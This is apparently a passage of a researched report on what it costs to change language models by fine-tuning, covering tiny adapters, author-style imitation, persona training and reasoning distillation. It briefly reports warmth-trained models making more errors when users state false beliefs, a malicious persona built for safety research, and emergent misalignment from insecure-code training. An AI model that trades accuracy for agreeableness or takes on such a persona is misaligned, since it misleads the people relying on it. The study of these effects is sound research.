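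This result follows partly from the measure, which doesn't count information stored in the weights. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, and whatever the model learned from them no longer has to be in the program. Post-training for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge may explain some of the drop. The models also went through more pretraining between the two checkpoints, 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, so post-training may not account for the whole drop.

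### Short programs can be expensive

Program length doesn't include the work of finding the program. IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues made one. They had Olmo 3 32B Think, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on similar instructions, write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts, and kept 37,000 correct ones. The program length excludes the GPU time used to generate all 150,000 answers. It also excludes the many training runs with different settings, of which the published curve keeps only the best. Even a short data program has to carry out its fine-tuning before it can answer a question.

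Nobody knows how close these lengths are to the shortest possible. The researchers tried to shorten them by storing a few batches of examples together with a small set of numbers that control how strongly each batch changes each layer. This didn't help, and they can't tell whether the existing programs are already near the limit or the idea was a poor one. They also can't measure how long a program would have to be without any model. These tasks are plausibly complex to begin with, but the experiments don't establish that.

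### Is reasoning more than superficial?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis differently in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze every layer of the Llama 2 base model except the last, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained this last layer to imitate the predictions of Llama 2's chat version. Only the frozen layers combine information from different parts of the text, so training the last layer can change only which words the model chooses based on that combined information. Chen and colleagues call whatever the last layer learns superficial.

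On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 3.7%, the version with the new last layer scored 14.0% and the chat model scored 23.0%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the scores were 6.6%, 22.6% and 32.4%. On average, the new layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. It also reduced toxic answers to zero, as full training had. In one maths problem, the model with the new layer used the same step-by-step layout as the chat model and got all three subtotals right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of what chat training adds is superficial, but that reasoning needs deeper changes.

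Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to limit the word "superficial" to changes that a single linear layer can make. They applied the method to Olmo 3 7B and got long programs with low scores. The programs are long because a model's last layer is large. In Llama 2 7B, for example, it has 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, about 131 million, which take up 262 megabytes. A prompt can be a million times smaller and still affect the calculations in every layer.

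The reply depends on having a strong base model. On Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues found that the URIAL prompt reached only 4.9% on GSM8K, well below the score with the new last layer. Still, the two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues show that improving reasoning requires changing the model's internal calculations, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that a few hundred bytes can be enough to make those changes in a strong base model.

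### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters far smaller than LoRA can. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W acts most strongly, and the program can calculate them from W. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ, which all the layers can share. Thirteen coefficients at 16 bits each take 26 bytes.

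Reinforcement learning on GSM8K with these 26 bytes raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished assistant, from 76% to 91%. With 120 coefficients, the score reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached only 83% and 84% at the same two sizes. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to what the model has to learn under each method. SFT trains it to reproduce the whole of a worked solution, including wording and layout that have nothing to do with correctness. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earns a reward worth at most one bit, but that bit is entirely about correctness. They suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and mainly learns a style, such as writing longer solutions.

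The size of the gain is uncertain. The same study also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another paper, which would leave a gain of under four points. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, it reports that full fine-tuning raised the score from 64.6% to 78.2%. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested trained and untrained models in the same way and found that even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points to this assistant's score. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have reduced the gain, but part of the difference between the two studies is probably due to a starting score that was too low in the first.

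In experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, training four coefficients with reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score of the base model Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points. Training 256 coefficients raised it by 16.9 points, and training a LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5. But Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 points from four coefficients or fewer. Morris and colleagues likewise found that Llama models need about ten times as many coefficients as Qwen models. They say Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems, which would leave less for a tiny adapter to add.

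The figure of 26 bytes also leaves out the code that builds the adapter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the usual accounting for TinyLoRA, which counts the adapter's position, the random matrices and the number of coefficients as zero bits because the researchers fix them before training. That is reasonable when comparing TinyLoRA adapters with each other, but it would be unfair when comparing them with the programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whose script for running a LoRA adapter is forty times as long as the thirteen coefficients.

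Finding the 26 bytes of coefficients takes a significant amount of computing. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 attempts. If an attempt averages 300 tokens, and generation runs at a tenth of training speed as assumed earlier, one run takes about 3.4 H100-hours. They tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so the full search would take around 72 H100-hours and cost about $200 at October 2026 prices.

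The number of generated answers needed to find an adapter of a given length can differ fifty-fold depending on the search method. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones. For adapters with up to four coefficients, Bayesian optimisation matched reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated answers, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning, though the average gains were only one to three points.

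Other experiments also show that small updates can produce much of the improvement from full training. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. This held across several domains and model families. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a LoRA adapter with under 0.5% of the model's parameters matched the maths scores of models trained with reinforcement learning.

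### Telling elicitation from teaching

A short program suggests that the model already had the ability, but task complexity doesn't test this directly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure that is meant to. It counts the bits needed to encode the training answers one after another while the model learns from them, then subtracts the bits that the finished model would still need. The remainder measures how much the model learned that also helps with new examples. When training elicits an existing ability, the remainder should be small relative to the improvement, and each extra example should add less to it. Teaching a missing ability should take many more bits.

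*Bits That Count* applied the measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and varied what the model already knew in controlled experiments. Eliciting what a model already knew took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it something new to reach a similar score. In many cases, elicitation took only a few bits from a single example.

By this standard, the jump to 72% on GSM8K looks like elicitation, since 191 bytes is too little to explain arithmetic and word problems. But Llama 3 couldn't have predicted the details of the news events that Raghavendra and colleagues taught it, so any program that makes it answer questions about those events has to contain the details.

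## What does it cost to change a model's style or persona?

A model's style is one of the cheapest things to change. A hundred examples and a few cents of GPU time can give it a new format or tone. Imitating a particular novelist well enough to win over trained readers has cost about $81 per author on a commercial fine-tuning service. A character that persists when users try to break it takes about 14 million tokens of training text, which costs several dollars in computing for a small model. The main alternative, a system prompt, needs no training. It is a set of instructions that the operator puts before every conversation.

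Format is the layout of an answer, such as a list or set headings. Tone is the attitude it conveys, such as warm or curt. An author's style also includes word choice, rhythm, imagery and what the writer leaves unsaid. A character is a set of traits that show on any topic and remain when a user tries to talk the model out of them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the ordinary helpful assistant as one such character, which post-training teaches the base model to play. Giving a finished assistant a new character therefore means replacing the one it already has.

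### Format and tone

Experiments with LIMA and by Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that a hundred examples or fewer can be enough to teach a model a format. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for three passes through a hundred examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 30 seconds on an H100 and costs about 2 cents at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour.

Tone can be just as cheap. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted a voice assistant that sounds natural when it reads its answers aloud. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers based on Wikipedia, then rephrase the answers as someone might say them. To measure the result, they used the Flesch reading-ease score:

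206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A reply counted as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale. Sentences of 12 words with 1.5 syllables per word score 68, while sentences of 20 words with 1.7 syllables per word score 43. The original models consistently failed, even with a system prompt asking for a conversational tone. After training on 100 examples, most versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model passed more than 90% of the time, and using more than 1,000 examples added little. The 100-example run takes about a second on an H100, less time than loading the model.

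The score is crude, however, because a string of abrupt, childish sentences would also pass. Marquardt and Brule, of the company Restack, also used the score to select the training examples, so fine-tuning taught the models to produce text that scores well.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used more data in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. Then they fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Their warmth score uses an older model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" and "The stranger said". The score rose mainly during the first two passes through the data. If a pair of messages averages 300 tokens, two passes cost about 20 cents for the 8-billion-parameter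 model and $1.80 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

The warmer models also made more mistakes on factual and medical questions. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and school maths barely changed, except for one drop in the smallest model, so a developer who checked only those tests and the warmth score would have missed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, and these stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate, which suggests that warmth itself caused the errors. A system prompt asking for warmth also led to more errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

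### One author's style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of famous authors with imitations by skilled humans. The researchers hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative-writing programmes, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

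For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, split them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. Each training example pairs a prompt asking for that content in the author's style with the author's real passage. This produces thousands of examples without anyone having to write them. The researchers left out the passages the test was based on.

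The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. This is how often each group chose the AI excerpt:

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
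| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The 74% in the table corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16. The odds of choosing the AI excerpt are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human one are the inverse, about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is the same as squaring 2.85. The percentages for prompted models come from reversing this calculation.

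*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures match the table's results for writing quality if they count the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair. A blind test can give opposite answers about the same prompted text, depending on who the readers are. General readers mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

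Fine-tuning also removed many of the traits that make AI writing recognizable, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning isn't entirely fair. The prompted results are averaged over three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from one model and 30 authors, with one excerpt per author. The researchers regenerated fine-tuned excerpts that copied the author's text or missed required content, and had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing, so readers judged lightly edited work. Readers also saw only short passages for which the model had been given the events, so the results are little evidence of whether it could plan a novel.

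In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4o and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the researchers note that the $81 excludes the human work of turning raw text into a book. Generating the text accounts for $3 of the $81. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens, so the other $78 paid for training on about 3 million tokens. An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters could process that many in under an hour of H100 time, for about $2.50. Most of the $81 may therefore reflect OpenAI's pricing, but the company hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so its computing costs are unknown.

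Authors with more books didn't get better imitations. The correlation between the amount of text and the improvement over prompting was below 0.1, and Tony Tulathimutte had only two books to train on. This suggests that two books can be enough, though comparing different authors can't show how much worse Haruki Murakami's model would be if it were trained on only two of his 22 books.

Much smaller models can also learn novelists' styles, at least at the level of single sentences. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025), full fine-tuning of GPT-Neo, an old model with 1.4 billion parameters, took 5 hours 21 minutes and 44 gigabytes, while LoRA took 4 hours 52 minutes and 12 gigabytes. The experts who looked at the results recognised the novelists' styles but did not evaluate the sentences systematically.

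### Training a character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete method for giving a model a new character. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all finished assistants. The 11 personas included a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one, as well as a malicious one meant for safety research. For each persona, they did the following:

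1. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. One for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. They gave this constitution to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and had it answer a set of prompts in character. The model they wanted to change answered the same prompts without the constitution. The prompts came from LIMA's dataset and from a new collection related to the persona.
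3. They trained the smaller model to favour the in-character answers over its own. This stage used about 6 million tokens.
4. They had the newly trained model write 10,000 reflections on itself, such as diary entries and biographies, and hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself.
5. They fine-tuned the model on these 12,000 texts, which contain about 8 million tokens.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

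loss = −log σ(β × (Δchosen − Δrejected)).

Each Δ is the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability since training began. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls when the in-character answer becomes more probable relative to the ordinary one. Maiya and colleagues removed the constitution from the training examples, so the model learned to show the traits without being told to.

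By the compute rule, training an 8-billion-parameter model on both sets takes about half an hour on an H100. Generating the reflections and conversations takes nearly an hour more, if generation runs at a tenth of training speed. One persona should cost roughly $5 to $10, including the answers from the second step. The whole project cost more because the researchers revised the constitutions after testing early models.

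Smaller datasets may not work at all. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of character training. The paper also recommends writing constitutions as descriptions of who the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", rather than as rules for particular situations.

### Does a trained character hold better than a prompt?

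Maiya and colleagues tested whether models would stay in character by giving each one 500 prompts, followed by instructions such as to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. They trained a small classifier to recognise the 11 personas and used it to check whether the answers were still in character. Models given a persona through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Fine-tuned models stayed in character most reliably on average, ahead of models changed by activation steering, which pushes a model's internal signals in a chosen direction while it writes. Steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

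In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after the full method for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. Training on the self-written texts therefore made the character considerably more stable.

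To compare the models' personalities, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which. They then used GLM 4.5 Air to infer the chosen trait from the model's answer. They didn't ask models to describe their own personalities, because such self-reports often don't match how people perceive them. Repeating the test 25,000 times produced a ranking of about 150 traits. Training with the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so their characters had become more similar.

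GLM 4.5 Air also judged the trained models' answers more coherent than the prompted models' in 89% of cases for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. GLM had written the in-character training answers itself, so it may favour writing like its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend checking the results with human raters. They tested only models with under 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow a system prompt more faithfully.

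Staying in character isn't always desirable, either. One of the test instructions politely asks for a neutral tone, and a model that stays sarcastic is ignoring a reasonable request. That may suit a game character but would be a defect in a general assistant.

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) warns of another weakness in questionnaires. Rewording the test prompt can change the measured personality, which makes it hard to tell whether training had any effect. Narrow training data can also change a model's character more widely than intended. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code made models' answers in a given persona 75% less stable on average, and even the harmless control training made them 60% less stable.

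### When training is worth the price

| Change | Training data | Approximate cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Format, 7B model | 100 examples | $0.02 |
| Conversational tone, 1B model | 100 examples | under $0.01 |
| Warmth, 8B to 70B models | 3,667 message pairs | $0.20 to $1.80 |
| One author's style, GPT-4o | the author's complete works | $22 to $273 |
| Stable character, 8B model | 14 million tokens | $5 to $10, including generated data |

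A system prompt adds a small cost to every request. For an 8-billion-parameter model, processing 1,000 extra tokens takes about 0.04 seconds on an H100, which costs 0.003 cents. An $8 training run that replaced the prompt would pay for itself only after more than 250,000 requests, or later still if the operator stores and reuses the computation for the prompt. Few operators would save enough to pay for even an afternoon of an engineer's time, so the better reason to train is that the prompt doesn't work well enough.

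Making the prompt longer doesn't always help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave a model up to 20 excerpts from an author and found that its imitation was best with five. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that prompted models still struggle to imitate how ordinary people write emails and blog posts. A user who creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 says in an OpenAI forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, that a prompt and retrieved documents weren't enough for a consistent personality.

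Training is therefore most useful for a small model that ignores style instructions, for an author's style that has to convince experts, and for a character that users will try to break. A prompt may be enough for pleasant prose aimed at general readers. The readers in the author experiment preferred the prompted models' writing to the human writers', and generating 100,000 words that way cost $3.

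OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service used in that experiment. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Anyone who wants to train a new author's style after that January date will need another provider or an open-weight model. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried the open-weight Llama 3.1 but left it out because it followed long prompts poorly, so their results don't show whether a fine-tuned open model would appeal to the same readers.

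## How many worked solutions does it take to teach long reasoning?

Training on a thousand worked solutions, which took about $19 of GPU time, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 27% to 50%. A 7-billion-parameter model needed somewhere between 12,000 and 100,000 solutions to reach the same score. In both cases a stronger model wrote the solutions, and generating them can cost as much as the training or far more.

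Before it answers, a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of working, trying an approach, checking the result and often starting again. This helps a lot on hard problems. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with its reasoning switched on and off. Using the same weights, it solved 61.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with reasoning on and 4.0% with it off.

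The cheapest way to get this behaviour into another model is distillation:

1. Collect problems, preferably with known answers.
2. Have a teacher model write one or more long solutions to each.
3. Throw out the bad solutions, such as those with a wrong final answer.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, including all of the working.

DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 along with several smaller models trained on R1's solutions. Anyone could read R1's reasoning, so other groups soon trained models on its solutions too.

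The length of the worked solutions matters a great deal. Guha and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 solutions averaging 11,600 tokens, and it solved 34% of the AIME 2024 problems. They then cut the self-checking passages, which begin with words like "wait", and the average solution shrank to about 330 tokens. A model trained on these shorter solutions solved 5%.

### What the main projects used

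In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. They compared the result with Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, which were each trained on 17,000 examples, and with DeepSeek's distilled model, which was trained on 800,000. All of these 32-billion-parameter models start from some version of Qwen2.5 32B.

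The s1 comparison doesn't include training times for the other groups' models, so the table's figures for them are estimates based on two measured runs. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 394 H100-hours for 59,000 examples. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up open reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports 2,880 H100-hours for 114,000 examples, nearly four times as many hours per example. The costs are based on the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour.

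| Model | Examples | H100-hours | Cost of final run | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untrained | 0 | 0 | $0 | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 7 | $19 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 110–430 (estimate) | $310–$1,200 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 110–430 (estimate) | $310–$1,200 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| s1's full pool | 59,000 | 394 | $1,080 | 53.3% | 58.1% |
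| R1-Distill 32B | 800,000 | 5,300–20,000 (estimate) | $15,000–$55,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 0 | 0 | $0 | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1,200,000 | about 8,200 | $22,000 | 69.0% | 53.7% |

The compute figure in the last row is an estimate. OpenThoughts' model card, *OpenThinker3-7B*, gives the training time as 48 hours on "512 A100 nodes", but its settings list 512 devices. If each device is one GPU, that makes about 24,600 A100-hours. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's peak speed, so this is equivalent to about 8,200 H100-hours.

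AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the gap between s1 and Sky-T1 is two problems. The table still shows that the number of examples explains only part of the result. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples but scored 20 points apart. One difference between them was the teacher model. Sky-T1 learned from an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, and Bespoke-32B learned from R1.

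### Why a thousand can be enough

Muennighoff and colleagues chose the thousand examples in s1 from 59,029 questions, which they gathered from 16 sources, including olympiad problems, past AIME papers and the probability section of Stanford's statistics PhD exam. They had Gemini write a solution to each question. Removing failed requests and badly formatted examples left 51,581. They then tested two Qwen models, one of which they would later train, on these questions and dropped any that either model could solve, which left 24,496. Finally, they drew questions from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions, until they had a thousand.

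This selection seems to have mattered. A thousand examples picked at random from the pool gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, and a thousand picked only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the model before this training. Training on the whole pool took 56 times as much compute as training on the selected thousand, and the resulting model solved one more problem. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

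*LIMO* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed much the same plan with 817 hand-picked problems, which would cost about as little to train on.

The student model also has to be capable before this training starts. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84% of MATH-500. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it had been trained on large amounts of reasoning in pretraining, and that their examples only activate an existing ability. They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis from LIMA. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise describes reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights", but it presents s1 as its own work, so it isn't independent support.

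The errors in the training data are better evidence. By the team's own grading, only 53.6% of the thousand solutions are correct. If the student were learning mathematics from them, the errors should do serious damage. The training's success makes much more sense if the student is learning to work at length, doubt a result and try again, since a failed attempt can demonstrate all of that.

The s1 team also lengthened the model's thinking without further training. Whenever the model produced a stop marker, their software replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model went on to recheck its work. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems, before the benefit levelled off.

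### From a thousand examples to a million

Guha and colleagues found that more data is worth the money for smaller students, though the s1 result might suggest otherwise. They ran more than a thousand experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, nearly all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, and then scaled up the best recipe. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and this table uses those published between May 2023 and May 2024.

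| Test | Untrained | 12,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 34.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| MATH-500 | 70.8% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 40.7% | 43.7% | 64.5% |

On AIME 2024, the model gained about 22 points per tenfold increase in data between 12,000 and 100,000 examples, and about 14 points per tenfold increase after that. Extending the 22-point slope back to a thousand examples would give a score of about 10%, which is lower than the model's score before training. The curve is therefore probably flatter below 12,000 examples, and a 7-billion-parameter student likely gains much less from its first thousand examples than the 32-billion-parameter student in s1 did.

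The other tests have quite different curves. Almost all of the gain on MATH-500 came within the first 100,000 examples. Most of the coding gain came after that point, perhaps because only 250,000 of the 1.2 million examples are about code. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge, the score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Part of the first jump on GPQA Diamond may come from the model learning to give its answer in the expected form, because its score before this training, 24.6%, is about what random guessing would get on four-option questions.

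Using all 59,000 examples in s1 added little because the team's own filters had rejected, or would have rejected, most of the additional 58,000. More than half of the pool was questions that were badly formatted or that a Qwen model could already solve. The student still had room to improve, since R1-Distill reached 72.6% from the same family of models. Guha and colleagues, by contrast, filtered first and scaled afterwards.

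Some of their findings about the recipe go against common advice:

- Two good sources of coding questions beat a mixture of sixteen, by about five points averaged over all the tests. Variety of questions, which helped so much in LIMA, did not help here.
- Choosing hard questions worked, and so did choosing questions that make a model write a long answer. The best of these filters added four to six points over random choice, averaged over all the tests.
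- Having the teacher answer each question 16 times worked about as well as finding 16 times as many questions. This is how 75,000 questions became 1.2 million examples.
- Throwing out wrong answers didn't help. With maths data, GPT-checked solutions gave an average score of 40.0% and a random selection of the same size gave 41.6%.

With an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, however, checking the answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 62.1% to 64.5%. Checking, the standard third step of the method, may therefore be worth doing only for larger students.

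A teacher's own test scores were also a poor guide to how much its students learned. R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance exams, yet students learned more from QwQ-32B. Claude 3.7, a strong closed model, did badly as a teacher. A student trained on its solutions to the thousand s1 questions scored 51.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 63.6% for R1's solutions and 59.6% for Gemini's.

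### Weaker and older students

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, had seen less success with mathematics to begin with. Guha and colleagues trained it and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 100,000 examples:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.7% → 37.0% | 15.0% → 54.3% |
| MATH-500 | 43.2% → 83.8% | 70.6% → 89.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 25.8% → 45.1% | 23.7% → 51.0% |
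| LiveCodeBench | 13.1% → 44.4% | 33.0% → 43.7% |

The weaker model caught up or nearly caught up on coding and the easier maths test, but stayed 17 points behind on competition problems. A hundred thousand examples can evidently make up for a lot of missing preparation, though a thousand probably can't.

Model size matters even more. In a 2026 experiment, described below in the part on on-policy distillation, two Qwen3 base models learned from the same 192,000 solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% on AIME 2024, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 8.8%.

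All of these scores should be read with care, because a high AIME score doesn't guarantee dependable reasoning. Guha and colleagues gave distilled models several versions of a simple word problem, which differed in details such as the numbers but could be solved the same way. The success rate varied widely between versions, for s1 and LIMO as well as for models trained on far more data. It also varied for models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so distillation may not be the cause.

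### What the teacher costs

The $19 training cost for s1 excludes the cost of generating solutions with Gemini. The team generated solutions to all 59,029 questions because it used their length to choose which questions to keep. The Indian Express gives a price of $15 per million output tokens for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model from July 2026. At that price, if the solutions averaged 4,000 tokens, they would cost about $3,500, more than 180 times the cost of the training run.

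The cost of OpenThinker3-7B depends on who runs the teacher. OpenThoughts used QwQ-32B to write all 1.2 million solutions, which come to about 14 billion tokens at 11,600 tokens each. If generation runs at a tenth of training speed, the compute rule gives about 6,200 H100-hours, which cost $17,000, compared with $22,000 for training. Buying the same number of tokens at Kimi K3's price would cost about $209,000.

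The experiments cost more than either. Each of the thousand-plus trials used 31,600 examples, so together they processed at least 26 times as many examples as the final run. At the same rate per example, training alone comes to nearly $600,000. Only the first team has to pay this, because OpenThoughts has published the dataset, and anyone who downloads it gets the teacher's solutions and the results of the experiments for free.

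For narrow tasks, a student model can need very little output from its teacher and can even outperform it. Guha and colleagues asked R1 five times whether each of 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions was liberal, conservative or neither, and kept the responses that matched the majority answer. Training on these responses raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 27% to 82%, compared with 74% for R1.

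### Letting the student write

Ordinary distillation has a built-in weakness. The student trains only on the teacher's text, but when it solves a problem alone it has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes, which the training never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions and the teacher scores every token. Training then minimises

KL = average over the student's solutions of Σₜ log [ p_student(xₜ) / p_teacher(xₜ) ],

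where xₜ is the token at position t and each p is the probability that a model gives this token after the ones before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the term is log 10, or 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher finds the token twice as likely as the student does, the term is −0.7 and training makes it more likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every word, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one verdict per solution.

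On-policy distillation is slow because the student has to write new solutions throughout training. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid most of this writing by stopping the student early and training only on the start of each solution. Its batch sizes and learning rates came from a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which had promoted on-policy distillation. The student was the Qwen3 8B base model, and the on-policy teacher was the finished Qwen3 8B. The dollar figures again count three A100-hours as one H100-hour.

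| Method | Hours on eight A100s | Approximate cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | $0 | 5.2% | 2.1% | 17.6% |
| Ordinary distillation | 56.7 | $410 | 41.7% | 34.6% | 42.2% |
| On-policy, whole solutions | 148.3 | $1,080 | 44.2% | 33.5% | 48.8% |
| On-policy, growing start | 53.0 | $390 | 44.0% | 33.5% | 48.3% |
| On-policy, first 2,048 tokens | 9.8 | $70 | 39.2% | 31.3% | 40.0% |

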